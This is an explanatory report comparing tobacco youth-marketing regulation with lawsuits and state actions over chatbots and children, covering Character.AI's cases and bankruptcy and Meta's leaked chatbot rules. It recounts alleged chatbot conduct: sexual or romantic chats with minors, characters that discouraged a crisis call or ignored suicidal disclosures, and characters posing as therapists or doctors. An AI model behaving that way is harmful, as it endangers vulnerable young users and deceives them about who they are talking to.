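The FDA replied that a ban would be dangerous, because millions of people would suffer withdrawal and a black market might sell them something worse. The majority answered that this was a judgement about the safety of a ban, when the law required a judgement about the safety of the product. O'Connor cited the phrase "a pediatric disease" among the findings that made cigarettes too dangerous for the FDA to regulate. The four dissenters thought that cigarettes plainly met the legal definition of a drug or device, and that the law's purpose of protecting health supported the FDA's position (Redhead and Smith, 2013, *FDA Final Rule Restricting the Sale and Distribution of Cigarettes*).

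### The McCain bill and the Master Settlement Agreement

In June 1997, while the FDA case was in the courts, the companies and the states suing them announced a national settlement. The companies would accept limits on nicotine and marketing, including an end to Joe Camel and the Marlboro Man, and in return would escape their largest lawsuits. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported at the time that the deal needed approval from Congress, partly because it limited consumers' right to sue.

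Senator John McCain's bill to carry out the settlement was much tougher than the deal. It would have added $1.10 to the price of a pack over five years, confirmed the FDA's authority and fined companies if teenage smoking did not fall fast enough. The companies withdrew their support in April 1998 and paid for a national advertising campaign against the bill. The advertisements called it an enormous tax on working people, presenting adults as the victims. The aim of protecting children won majority support in the Senate, but not enough to pass a bill that adult smokers would visibly pay for. On 17 June, 57 senators voted to end debate, three short of the 60 needed, and the bill died.

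The Master Settlement Agreement, signed that November, needed no vote in Congress because it was a contract between the companies and the states. Its youth provisions resemble the FDA rule and in places go further. It bans targeting young people and using cartoons, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Summary of Key Points in the Master Settlement Agreement*. It also bans most outdoor advertising and all clothing with brand logos. The companies had to finance an anti-smoking foundation and keep their documents open to the public, according to the Wyoming Attorney General's *Master Settlement Agreement*. They did not admit wrongdoing, and only the states can enforce the agreement.

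The youth-marketing charge was only partly responsible for these terms. The states had sued to recover what they spent on treating sick smokers, nearly all of them adults, and the size of those claims pushed the companies to settle. The money also affected adult smokers more than any of the marketing limits did. The companies agreed to annual payments that have no end date and vary with the number of cigarettes they sell, and within days of signing they raised wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack. The increase worked much like the tax that the Senate had just refused to pass, and smokers of all ages paid it.

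The companies could still use magazines, shop displays and discounts. Cigarette makers spent about $5 billion on advertising and promotion in 1992 and more than $13 billion in 2005, when most of the money went on price cuts. Reynolds did not change its magazine advertising policy until March 2001, on the day California sued it for reaching too many teenage readers, according to a federal judge quoted by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. Reynolds lost the case and paid $17.25 million in 2004. That year it was selling Camels in flavours such as Twista Lime. In 2006, under pressure from state attorneys general, it agreed to stop marketing them.

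In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler, who shares the FDA commissioner's surname, ruled that the major companies had broken civil racketeering law by deceiving the public for decades. She found that they had marketed to young people to recruit replacement smokers. *Harmful Marketing* (Westling, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) reports that she also ruled that marketing was a cause of young people starting to smoke. The Federal Trade Commission had split over that question in 1994 and 1997. By 2006 the evidence included randomized trials in which cigarette advertisements made young people's attitudes to smoking more favourable. These trials measured attitudes, so the link to actual smoking still depended on surveys that followed teenagers over time.

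Judge Kessler ordered the companies to publish corrective statements on five subjects, including addiction and secondhand smoke but not marketing to children. After years of appeals, the statements first appeared on television and in newspapers in November 2017. In a 2018 survey of 3,484 adults, about 41% had seen them, according to *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults* (Chido-Amajuoyi, Yu and colleagues, 2019).

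### Free speech and the 2009 Act

Massachusetts had banned outdoor tobacco advertising within 1,000 feet of schools and playgrounds, the same distance as in the FDA's failed rule. In *Lorillard Tobacco Co. v. Reilly* (2001), the Supreme Court struck down the ban for cigarettes because federal labelling law pre-empted it, and for cigars and smokeless tobacco because it violated the First Amendment, which protects truthful advertising of lawful products. The companies argued that the ban covered about nine-tenths of Boston, Worcester and Springfield, leaving them few places to advertise to adults.

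The court accepted that preventing under-age tobacco use was an important aim. But it held that a company has a right to tell adults about a product they may lawfully buy, and that a state may not stop it from doing so simply because children might also see or hear the message. The justices did uphold the state's ban on self-service displays, because keeping cigarettes behind a counter restricts how they are sold rather than what companies can say about them.

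Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in June 2009 through the Tobacco Control Act. The Act's first finding, which the FDA reproduces in *Section 2 of the Tobacco Control Act Findings*, calls children's use of tobacco "a pediatric disease of considerable proportions", which put Kessler's phrase into federal law fourteen years after the Columbia speech. The Act also removed the obstacle that had defeated the FDA in 2000. The FDA now has to decide whether a restriction is appropriate for protecting public health, counting the effects on both users and nonusers of tobacco, rather than whether a cigarette is safe.

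The Act, *111th Congress Public Law 31*, protects the adult market, and one of its stated purposes is to continue to allow sales to adults. It forbids the FDA to ban cigarettes or reduce their nicotine to zero, and as passed it also forbade the agency to set a purchase age above 18. It bans cigarettes with flavours such as strawberry and chocolate, which had hardly any of the market, but exempts menthol, which accounted for more than a quarter of American cigarette sales. Philip Morris, the market leader, supported the Act. Smaller rivals complained that new limits on advertising would freeze market shares.

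The Act also states that it does not "establish a precedent with regard to any other industry", so campaigners who compare chatbots with cigarettes cannot say that Congress intended the comparison.

The FDA reissued its 1996 rule in 2010, leaving out the billboard ban because of *Lorillard*. The limits on sales fared much better in court than the limits on speech. Redhead and Smith report that a federal appeals court struck down the text-only requirement for print advertisements in 2012.

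| Measure | 1996 FDA rule | 1998 settlement | Federal rules since 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales to minors | Banned under 18 | No general ban | Banned under 18, then under 21 from 2019 |
| Outdoor advertising | Banned near schools and playgrounds | Mostly banned | Omitted after *Lorillard* |
| Print advertising | Text only, unless readers were almost all adults | Allowed if not aimed at young people | Text-only rule struck down in 2012 |
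| Branded clothing | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Brand sponsorship | Banned | Generally one per company each year | Banned |

### The case against a youth-only message

Some of the tobacco industry's strongest critics thought that concentrating on children had helped the industry. In *Tobacco Industry Youth Smoking Prevention Programs*, Landman, Ling and Glantz (2002) examined internal documents about the prevention programmes that cigarette companies had run since the 1980s. They concluded that the companies created these programmes to head off legislation and used them around the world to fight taxes, smoke-free laws and limits on marketing.

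The most telling evidence is how Philip Morris defined success for its youth programmes. According to Youth Today's summary of the research (2002), a programme was meant to produce a "reduction in legislation introduced and passed restricting or banning our sales", along with new laws that favoured the industry. A programme meant to reduce teenage smoking would presumably have been judged by how many teenagers smoked.

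If a state legislator proposes a cigarette tax to discourage teenagers from smoking, a tobacco company might agree that children shouldn't smoke, offer to pay for a school programme and suggest giving it a few years before doing anything drastic. The legislator could then announce a victory for children, and the company would keep its prices down. Westling and colleagues describe how the industry introduced a campaign of this kind, supposedly meant to help parents keep their children from smoking, in states that were considering limits on marketing to young people.

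The companies could also support laws that cost them little. Altria, Philip Morris's parent company, has claimed credit for minimum-age laws. "We led the effort on that", its chief executive said, in a remark quoted in *Drawing on Adolescent Psychology to Achieve Tobacco-Free Generations*. That article argues that companies can afford to support age limits because the limits are ineffective. In Kessler's time the charge was plausible. Every state banned sales to minors, and yet minors managed to buy cigarettes from vending machines in at least 82% of attempts in the studies he cited. (AI companies have since backed some of the weaker bills on chatbots and children.)

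The programmes' message may also have been a problem. They presented smoking as a choice for adults and said little about disease or the effects of tobacco advertising. A fifteen-year-old who wants to seem grown up could take "wait until you're older" as a recommendation. In *Industry Should Pull Ads and States Should Fund Real Tobacco Prevention* (2006), the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids described a study which found that the industry's television advertisements were at best ineffective, and that those addressed to parents made teenagers more inclined to smoke. The group opposes the industry, but later research had a similar result. *What types of tobacco control public service advertisements work for Chinese adolescents?* found that an advertisement from Philip Morris's "Think. Don't Smoke" campaign was among the least effective of the anti-smoking advertisements shown to Chinese adolescents.

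The documents are good evidence of why companies ran the programmes, but weaker evidence that the focus on children kept stronger measures from passing, since many states raised taxes and banned smoking in restaurants during the same years. Landman and colleagues wanted companies out of youth prevention altogether, which is a narrower demand than ending youth prevention itself.

Defenders of youth measures can point to the Monitoring the Future survey, in which the share of high-school seniors who had smoked in the past month fell from its 1997 peak to below 8% in 2018. Adult smoking fell much more slowly. Cigarette prices also rose sharply, so marketing limits and school lessons cannot account for the whole decline.

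The best evidence that a youth programme reduced smoking comes from "truth", a campaign run by the foundation that the 1998 settlement created. Matthew Farrelly and colleagues compared places where teenagers saw many of its advertisements with places where they saw few, and estimated in 2005 that the campaign accounted for about 22% of the drop in student smoking between 1999 and 2002. The advertisements told teenagers that cigarette companies were lying to them, the message the industry's critics had wanted all along, and never told them to wait until they were adults.

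### Secondhand smoke

Another argument, about secondhand smoke, affected adult smokers much more directly. A flight attendant in 1985 might breathe other people's smoke for eight hours without ever having bought a cigarette. The personal-responsibility defence is useless against her complaint because, like the child in Kessler's speech, she made no choice about smoking. But an age limit would not protect her, because the only way to do that is to stop adults from smoking around her.

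In 1978 the Roper Organization, a polling firm, told the Tobacco Institute that what a smoker does to himself may be his own business, but what he does to a non-smoker is a different matter. Roper called this "the most dangerous development to the viability of the tobacco industry" so far.

In 1986 the Surgeon General concluded that secondhand smoke causes disease, including lung cancer, in healthy non-smokers. Congress banned smoking on short domestic flights from 1988 and on nearly all domestic flights from 1990. California banned it in most indoor workplaces in 1995 and extended the ban to bars in 1998. A 45-year-old who had smoked for thirty years could ignore the decade's youth measures, but the workplace ban meant he had to go outside to smoke.

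Restrictions on smoking affected sales as well as social norms. A 1992 Philip Morris analysis found that people whose workplaces banned smoking entirely smoked 11% to 15% less than the average smoker and quit at a rate 84% above average. Some of that difference may reflect the kinds of workplaces that adopted bans first, such as offices with few heavy smokers. But Philip Morris had a commercial interest in finding a smaller effect.

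Smoke-free laws probably also did more than the youth-marketing charge to make adult smoking look abnormal. A smoking ban in a restaurant treats an adult's smoke as an injury to the people at the next table, whereas a ban on selling cigarettes to children implies that adults may smoke. Secondhand smoke can also harm children. About 767 million children worldwide were exposed to it in 2023, according to a September 2026 statement by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids.

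### Juul

Juul, a small e-cigarette that looked like a USB stick, went on sale in 2015. It heated a nicotine liquid instead of burning tobacco. Early advertisements showed attractive young people against bright backgrounds, and the flavours included mango and crème brûlée. The 1998 settlement bound only the companies that had signed it, so e-cigarette makers could legally use cartoons and billboards. The Association for Nonsmokers-Minnesota pointed out that one e-cigarette maker had already put a cartoon Santa on a billboard in Florida.

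In the federal National Youth Tobacco Survey, the share of high-school students who had used an e-cigarette in the past month rose from 11.7% in 2017 to 20.8% in 2018 and 27.5% in 2019. By then, more than half of the high-school students who vaped named Juul as their usual brand. This is stronger evidence of a product spreading among minors than anything in the Joe Camel record, because total e-cigarette use more than doubled in two years, while much of Camel's growth among teenagers could have come from switching brands.

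In September 2018 the FDA's commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, called teenage vaping an epidemic and gave Juul and four other manufacturers 60 days to say how they would stop it. He acknowledged that keeping children from taking up nicotine would also make it harder for adults to give up cigarettes. Juul pulled most of its flavours from shops that November and later stopped selling them altogether.

Congress then raised the federal purchase age for all tobacco products, including e-cigarettes, from 18 to 21. President Trump signed the change on 20 December 2019, fifteen months after Gottlieb's warning. Congress had taken fourteen years to pass a statute after Kessler's "pediatric disease" speech, but by 2018 the FDA already had authority over e-cigarettes, and the idea that nicotine addiction begins in childhood was written into the law. Juul and Altria, which had bought 35% of Juul for $12.8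 billion, both supported the new age limit at a time when they were under pressure to accept restrictions that were worse for them, such as a ban on flavours.

State attorneys general accused Juul of marketing to minors. Massachusetts alleged in 2020 that the company had bought advertising space on children's websites, including Nickelodeon's and Cartoon Network's. Juul denied targeting young people. In September 2022 it agreed to pay $438.5 million to 33 states and Puerto Rico, and in April 2023 it agreed to pay another $462 million to six states and the District of Columbia. Juul settled without admitting wrongdoing, and no court decided whether these allegations were true. The 2022 agreement barred Juul from showing anyone under 35 in its marketing but allowed the company to keep selling to adults.

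In June 2022 the FDA ordered Juul's products off the market. Its stated reason was that the company's toxicology data had not settled whether harmful chemicals might leak from the pods. A court blocked the order the next day, and the FDA suspended it within two weeks and withdrew it in 2024. On 17 July 2025 the FDA authorized the Juul device and its tobacco and menthol pods. As the law required, it weighed the benefit to adult smokers who switch against the risk that young people would start, and it decided that the benefit was greater. The number of school pupils using e-cigarettes had already fallen from about 2.5 million in 2022, as Westling and colleagues note, to about 1.6 million in 2024.

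Advocates of harm reduction, which means replacing a dangerous habit with a less dangerous one, object that this campaign harmed adult smokers. Most of the disease caused by cigarettes comes from the smoke. An adult smoker who switches completely to vaping stays addicted to nicotine but avoids most of the toxic chemicals. In an English trial of 886 smokers published in 2019, 18% of those given e-cigarettes had stopped smoking a year later, compared with 9.9% of those given patches, gum or similar products. Both groups also received counselling, which people who buy a Juul at a petrol station do not get.

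Westling and colleagues write that there is "minimal evidence" that e-cigarettes are safer than cigarettes. This understates the evidence that vaping exposes users to lower levels of toxic chemicals than smoking does, although nobody has yet observed the effects of forty years of vaping.

The objection is even more persuasive when applied to the law itself. Under the 2009 Act, a product needs the FDA's permission only if it was not already on sale in February 2007. Marlboro was already on sale, so it stayed on the market without having to show any benefit. Juul is very probably less harmful, yet its maker spent years defending the right to sell it. But smokers do not need a mango-flavoured product that a fourteen-year-old can easily hide in order to switch. Teenagers who would never have smoked are harmed if they become addicted to nicotine, even if they never light a cigarette. The 2025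 authorization is a workable compromise that allows pods in two flavours to be sold only to people aged 21 or older.

### What happened to the adult market

Juul's owners lost heavily, and by early 2023 Altria valued its $12.8 billion investment in the company at about $250 million. Cigarette makers did far better. In 2015, seventeen years after the settlement, the six largest in the world made more than $62 billion in profit, according to Westling and colleagues. In 2022 the FDA proposed a ban on menthol cigarettes, which would have changed what adults could buy, but the plan stalled, and the Trump administration withdrew it in January 2025.

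The clearest restriction on adults to come from the youth charge is the purchase age of 21. It took away the right to buy cigarettes from 18-to-20-year-olds, whom Reynolds's staff had counted among "younger adult smokers". Legislators could do this because many 18-year-olds are still at school and can buy cigarettes for younger friends.

Adult smoking in the United States fell from 42% in 1965 to 13.7% in 2018. Westling and colleagues credit the limits on marketing, along with higher taxes, help with quitting and public education. The timing of the decline does not show a distinct effect from the youth measures, because the rate fell by roughly half a percentage point a year both before and after the settlement in 1998, when about 24% of adults smoked.

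The effects of youth measures would appear slowly in that figure, however. Someone who was 15 in 2000 and decided not to smoke was only 33 in 2018, and most older smokers had started before the settlement. The youth-marketing charge probably shrank the adult market mainly by helping to cut the supply of replacement smokers that Reynolds's researchers had worried about in 1984. It left companies free to sell cigarettes to nearly every adult who already smoked.

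## Character.AI, from the first death lawsuit to bankruptcy

Character.AI was the first chatbot company that a parent sued over a child's death. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded it in November 2021. By March 2023 investors valued it at more than $1 billion, although it had no revenue (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and seven weeks later the winning bid for its app was worth about $32 million.

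### How the service worked and who used it

A user picked a character, which another user had usually created by writing a name, a greeting and a short description. A language model generated the character's replies for as long as the user kept typing. Many characters imitated celebrities or fictional figures, and their replies described gestures and facial expressions, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a republished CNN story. Nguyen (2026), writing on behalf of Oregon's attorney general in *Attorney General Rayfield Takes Action to Protect Kids and Consumers*, notes that others were children's cartoon characters or presented themselves as psychologists and doctors.

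The company's own records showed more than 21.6 million American accounts by March 2025, and more than 2.1 million of them, about one in ten, had a declared age under 18. These figures come from a complaint by Kentucky's attorney general. Other states later cited the complaint in a court notice, which Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) summarizes. The real share of minors was probably higher, because a twelve-year-old could enter a false birth date.

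The company accepted users from the age of 13. Apple's app store rated the app for ages 12 and up until the summer of 2024, when the rating rose to 17 and up. Meanwhile, the service carried suicide-themed characters. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, describes testing one that discouraged the reporters from calling a crisis line.

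Unlike R.J. Reynolds, which always denied wanting customers under 18, Character.AI openly and legally accepted teenage users. Its accusers therefore had little need to prove that minors were among its intended users, but they had to show that the product was unsafe for them. The company also could not easily claim that it didn't know its users' ages. *Willful Disregard Knowledge Standard CPA* (2025), a Georgetown study of a Colorado privacy law, points out that platforms such as Character.AI can learn that users are minors from the age they declare at sign-up.

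### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide that February. She later testified to the US Senate. The Tech Justice Law Project (2025), an advocacy group that helped bring the case, calls its suits against the company the first of their kind.

According to the complaint, Sewell began using Character.AI in April 2023 and within months had become withdrawn and quit his school's junior basketball team. He talked for hours with characters from *Game of Thrones*, and his conversations with one of them became romantic and sexual. He told that character he was thinking about suicide. Garcia alleged that the app neither broke off the conversation nor alerted an adult, and that the company had designed its characters to seem human and to keep children talking.

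The company denied responsibility. One of its safety executives told CBS News that Sewell had rewritten some of the character's replies to make them more explicit. The app let users edit replies, so this could be true. The argument is also a version of the personal-responsibility defence, used against a 14-year-old whom the company had accepted as a user.

Garcia made several legal claims, most of them common in lawsuits over defective cars or medicines. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway ruled on which claims could go ahead.

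| Claim | What Garcia argued | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The app's design was defective and it lacked adequate warnings, whether or not anyone was careless | Went ahead |
| Negligence | The company failed to take reasonable care over design and warnings | Went ahead |
| Negligence per se | The company broke laws that protect children from sexual solicitation, which is itself proof of carelessness | Went ahead |
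| Deceptive and unfair practices | Characters passed as real people or as licensed therapists | Went ahead |
| Unjust enrichment | The company kept Sewell's subscription fees and data | Went ahead |
| Wrongful death and survival | The company owed damages for the death and for what Sewell suffered before it | Went ahead |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | The company's conduct was outrageous, and deliberate or reckless | Dismissed |

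Garcia also sued the founders, Shazeer and De Freitas, along with Google and its parent company, Alphabet. She alleged that the two men had developed the underlying technology at Google, which thought it too risky to release, and that Google had then supplied the start-up with computing power. Google replied that it was a separate company and had not designed or managed the app. In August 2024 Google rehired the founders and dozens of their colleagues in a deal worth $2.7 billion. Garcia also had a practical reason to sue Google, because it could pay a large judgment and a start-up with little revenue might not be able to.

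### The ruling of May 2025

Character Technologies, the company behind the app, asked Conway to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protects its chatbots' output. Courts had rejected suits that blamed suicides on a rock song or a role-playing game, and the company argued that a conversation with a chatbot was no different. It added that users have a right to receive that output even if a chatbot has no rights itself.

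If that argument had succeeded, it might have ended most of the case. A parent generally can't win damages from a novelist whose book made a child despair, and the company wanted the same protection for its characters' replies. Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights, but she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech. A song or a game expresses something a person meant to convey, and in her view the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model do the same.

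She also ruled that the app was a product for Garcia's claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the chats. Never checking users' ages is a design defect in this sense, whereas a character's bleak remark about life is an idea, which product law does not cover. The distinction is sensible but may be hard to apply to a chatbot, because designers decide how affectionate or persistent a character will be, and the result appears only in its words.

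Conway dismissed Alphabet but kept Google in the case. She thought Garcia had plausibly alleged that Google supplied a component of the product and knowingly assisted its maker.

A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal wrong. Conway therefore did not find that Character.AI was defective or that it caused Sewell's death. She left the speech question open for a later stage, when she would have had evidence about how the model produces its replies. Her order doesn't bind other courts, but it let Garcia's lawyers continue demanding documents and testimony.

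The company asked to appeal at once. It argued that the order might affect millions of Americans' access to ideas and information, according to MLex's *Character Technologies seeks appeal on question of users' rights* (2025). The parties settled before any appeals court decided whether a chatbot's output is speech.

### More families, and the ban on under-18 chat

Two Texas families sued in December 2024. One alleged that characters encouraged a 17-year-old boy with autism to harm himself and, when he complained about limits on his screen time, expressed sympathy for children who kill their parents. The other alleged that the app exposed a girl to sexual conversations from the age of nine. In September 2025, families filed two more suits in Colorado and one in New York. One of the Colorado cases concerned Juliana Peralta, who died by suicide in November 2023 at age 13. Her family said she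 had repeatedly told a character about her suicidal thoughts and that the app never directed her to help.

These suits gave similar accounts, which made it harder to treat Sewell's death as a freak event. But they are still allegations by a handful of families, most represented by the same lawyers, about an app with millions of young users. They can't show how often such harm occurred, or whether the teenagers would have been safe without the app.

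The company's safety measures followed the lawsuits. It began showing messages directing users to mental-health resources. By early 2025 it had also promised parental controls, stronger filters, notices about time spent and a separate model for minors, but not age verification, according to Futurism's *Waking Up the Moderators*.

On 29 October 2025 the company went much further, announcing that by 25 November it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, as Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) reports. Teenagers could still make stories and videos. In a statement quoted in Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, the company called these "extraordinary steps" and said they were in many respects more conservative than those of its peers. In 2026 it added more monitoring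 of conversations, more help for users who mention self-harm and a way for users to block one another.

Matthew Bergman, the families' lawyer, said that in 30 years of litigation he had not seen another company "take responsibility in this manner", according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*. The Kentucky Attorney General (2026), however, objected that the age limit applied only to users who reported being under 18, despite the company's claim to have introduced age assurance. Other states later complained that it did not cover Stories, the feature that replaced chat for teenagers, and that a new owner could reverse a voluntary policy at any time.

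The ban is the clearest thing the child-harm charge won from Character.AI. Adults kept the full service.

### Settlements and state cases

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's, on undisclosed terms. According to MLex's *Character Tech, Google settle Colorado suits over AI chatbots, parties tell court* (2026), the two companies had signed agreements with the Colorado minors by July but were still waiting for the courts to approve them. Settlements involving minors usually need a judge's approval, which may explain why the Colorado cases took longer to finish.

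The settlements presumably spared the families years of litigation, but they also kept the evidence from a jury, and the public lost its best chance to learn what the company's staff had known. The *Mangini* settlement required R.J. Reynolds to release its papers on youth marketing, but nothing comparable has come out of the Character.AI cases.

Kentucky sued the company and its founders on 8 January 2026, the day after news of the settlements. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* calls this the first action by a state against an AI chatbot. Kentucky accused them of violating consumer-protection and privacy law, arguing that the app's human-like design and weak safeguards had exposed minors to physical and mental harm. In such a suit, the state doesn't have to prove that the app caused a particular death, which is usually the hardest part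 of a family's case.

Several other states investigated the company and tried to negotiate terms with it, but they had not reached an agreement when it filed for bankruptcy. Kentucky's attorney general was still the only one to have sued. Pennsylvania's medical board had taken action in May over a character that allegedly claimed to be a licensed doctor.

### Why the company failed

Character.AI's chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" when he announced the bankruptcy. But in court the company cited its high costs first, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). That article also relays the figures that the news site 404 Media found in Adams's sworn declaration.

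| Item | Dollars per month |
|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | 13.8 million |
| Computing, 2025 | 10 million |
| Computing, January to August 2026 | about 7 million |
| Salaries and benefits, January to August 2026 | about 2.5 million |
| Revenue from all sources, at its peak | 5.3 million |
| Loss, August 2026 | 8 to 9 million |

These numbers make it unlikely that the lawsuits were the main cause of the bankruptcy. In 2024, mostly before Garcia sued, the company's monthly computing bill was more than twice its highest monthly revenue ever. The $150 million it had raised in 2023 would have covered that bill for about eleven months. By 2026 it had cut its computing costs roughly in half, partly by adapting free models instead of building its own, and had added advertising and in-app purchases. Computing and pay still came to about $9.5 million a month, which exceeded its revenue in even its best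 month by more than $4 million, before counting any legal fees.

The figures also give a rough upper limit for the legal bills. If August 2026 was typical of the year, everything other than computing and pay, including lawyers, cost less than about $5 million a month. That could still be a large sum for a company of this size. Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company called its legal costs a contributing cause of its bankruptcy but described a business that was unsustainable even without them.

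The under-18 ban probably cost Character.AI some revenue, but not enough to matter much. Declared minors held about a tenth of American accounts. If they also brought in a tenth of revenue, losing all of them would have cost about $500,000 a month at the peak.

The charge may have done more damage by scaring off investors. Many AI companies lose money and survive because investors keep funding them. Koebler argues that Character.AI differed from OpenAI and Anthropic mainly because it could not keep raising money. A fund manager might well hesitate to invest in a company facing lawsuits from grieving parents, scrutiny from dozens of attorneys general, and liabilities that nobody could estimate. Adams said that many employees had left because they doubted the company's future, and the charge may have caused some of those doubts.

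But investors had other reasons to stay away. The founders and many of their colleagues had gone back to Google before the first lawsuit, and the app was competing with ChatGPT and Gemini. No investor has said publicly that the lawsuits were decisive. Most likely, Character.AI was already failing, and the child-harm charge made a rescue much harder.

Juul also paid heavily to settle claims that it had harmed young people, but it had a profitable product to sell to adults and survived.

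### The fight over the chats

The bankruptcy raised a problem that had no equivalent in tobacco, because one of Character.AI's most valuable assets was a record of what its users had told it, including what children had said about self-harm and sex.

Two days after the filing, 39 states and the District of Columbia told the bankruptcy court what they would want from any buyer. Their conditions included:

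- age assurance that does not rely on the birth date a user types in
- limits on minors' open-ended chats, and safeguards for users in crisis
- the removal of characters that claim to be therapists, doctors or lawyers
- a chance for every user to delete their data before a sale
- no training of AI models on chats beyond what users and parents had agreed to

The court did not impose these terms on the bidding. It approved the sale rules on 4 November, after indicating that it would overrule the states' objections, and the company filed a standard contract for buyers the next day. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the contract contained none of the states' nine conditions. The contract also specified that investigations by attorneys general would not count as a material adverse change, a setback that can let a buyer back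 out.

On 14 November the company chose an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, formed the day before. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the bidder offered $10 million in cash and that its proposed contract put no limits on what it could do with the chats. The company asked the court to keep the bidder's backer secret. The judge refused, and the backer turned out to be Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

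By then 42 attorneys general, from both parties, had objected to the sale. "No court should sign off on that," said Dan Rayfield of Oregon in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, argued that the company had promised users it would not sell their data, but the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies called the company's privacy policy "ambiguous". The court ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale of user data, according to a statement by North Carolina's attorney general covered in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

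Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December with a bid that Character.AI valued at more than $32 million. About $24.7 million of it was cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Character.AI says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the buyer will keep the service running but will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18.

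Excluding those accounts meets the states' minimum demand on children's data on paper, but it probably leaves two gaps. If a child signed up with a false birth date, the company believes the account belongs to an adult. And a user who was 16 in the autumn of 2024 is now 18, so chats from that time may go to the buyer unless the final terms exclude them. The states had asked the court to protect all chats that users created as minors, whatever their age now.

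Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent licence to some of Character.AI's technology. It had already hired the company's previous chief executive and said it would take on most of the staff. The licence covers training and safety code but not user data or finished models, according to *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026). Few companies depend more on parents' trust than Disney, so its bid suggests that the stigma was attached to Character.AI as a company, not to its technology.

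Neither sale is final. The court has set a hearing for 7 and 8 December 2026, and the company expects to complete both deals around the end of the month. Bankruptcy pauses most private lawsuits against a company, but states can generally keep enforcing their laws, so Kentucky's case may be able to continue. If the judge approves the sale, adults will keep their characters and chat histories. In late November the service still had 12 million users, who spent an average of two hours a day on it.

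## Meta's leaked chatbot rules and the Senate hearing of September 2025

The Character.AI cases ended without showing the public what the company's staff had known. At Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, an internal rulebook did become public. On 14 August 2025, Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025) revealed that it had allowed the company's chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children.

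### The rulebook

The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", ran to more than 200 pages and covered Meta AI (the company's general-purpose assistant) and the other chatbots on its platforms. According to Jeff Horwitz, the reporter who obtained it, the rules defined which replies staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the models. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

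Rules like these shape a chatbot indirectly. If they list a kind of reply to a 13-year-old as acceptable, a contractor reviewing such a reply approves it, and training does not discourage similar ones.

The rules let chatbots flirt with children, engage in romantic role-play with them and praise their looks. One example involved an eight-year-old. But the rules forbade chatbots from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Other sections let chatbots make arguments that demeaned Black people, and produce false content if they labelled it untrue. The document also cautioned that acceptable replies were not necessarily ideal.

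Meta confirmed the document was genuine. It had removed the passages on flirting and role-play with children that month, after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said the company should never have allowed such conversations. He said Meta's policies already prohibited content that sexualizes children, but admitted enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta declined to release the revised rules.

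Meta had received several warnings before the leak. Senator Edward Markey wrote to the company in 2023 about the danger of chatbots to young users, and reminded it of this in 2025. State attorneys general had also written to Meta about its chatbots, according to Public Citizen's *State AGs warn big tech about AI use on kids*. In April 2025 Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote to the company after the Wall Street Journal reported that its chatbots had sexual conversations with minors. A Meta spokesman dismissed the reported use as "hypothetical".

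### From the leak to the hearing

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on crime, opened an inquiry the day after the Reuters story. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025), he gave Meta until 19 September to hand over every draft of the rules and to identify who had changed them, when and why. He also asked what the chatbots did when a user's age was unknown. Another Senate letter, published by the Office of Senator Schatz (2025) on 19 August, warned that children who confide in a chatbot are especially vulnerable to manipulative marketing.

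On 25 August, 44 attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies. Their national association, NAAG, lists them as coming from 42 states and two territories. They singled out Meta's rules, but also sent the letter to companies that had nothing to do with those rules, such as Anthropic and Apple. They promised to act faster than officials had on social media and ended with a threat, quoted by 404 Media (2025): "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it." They proposed no specific enforcement action.

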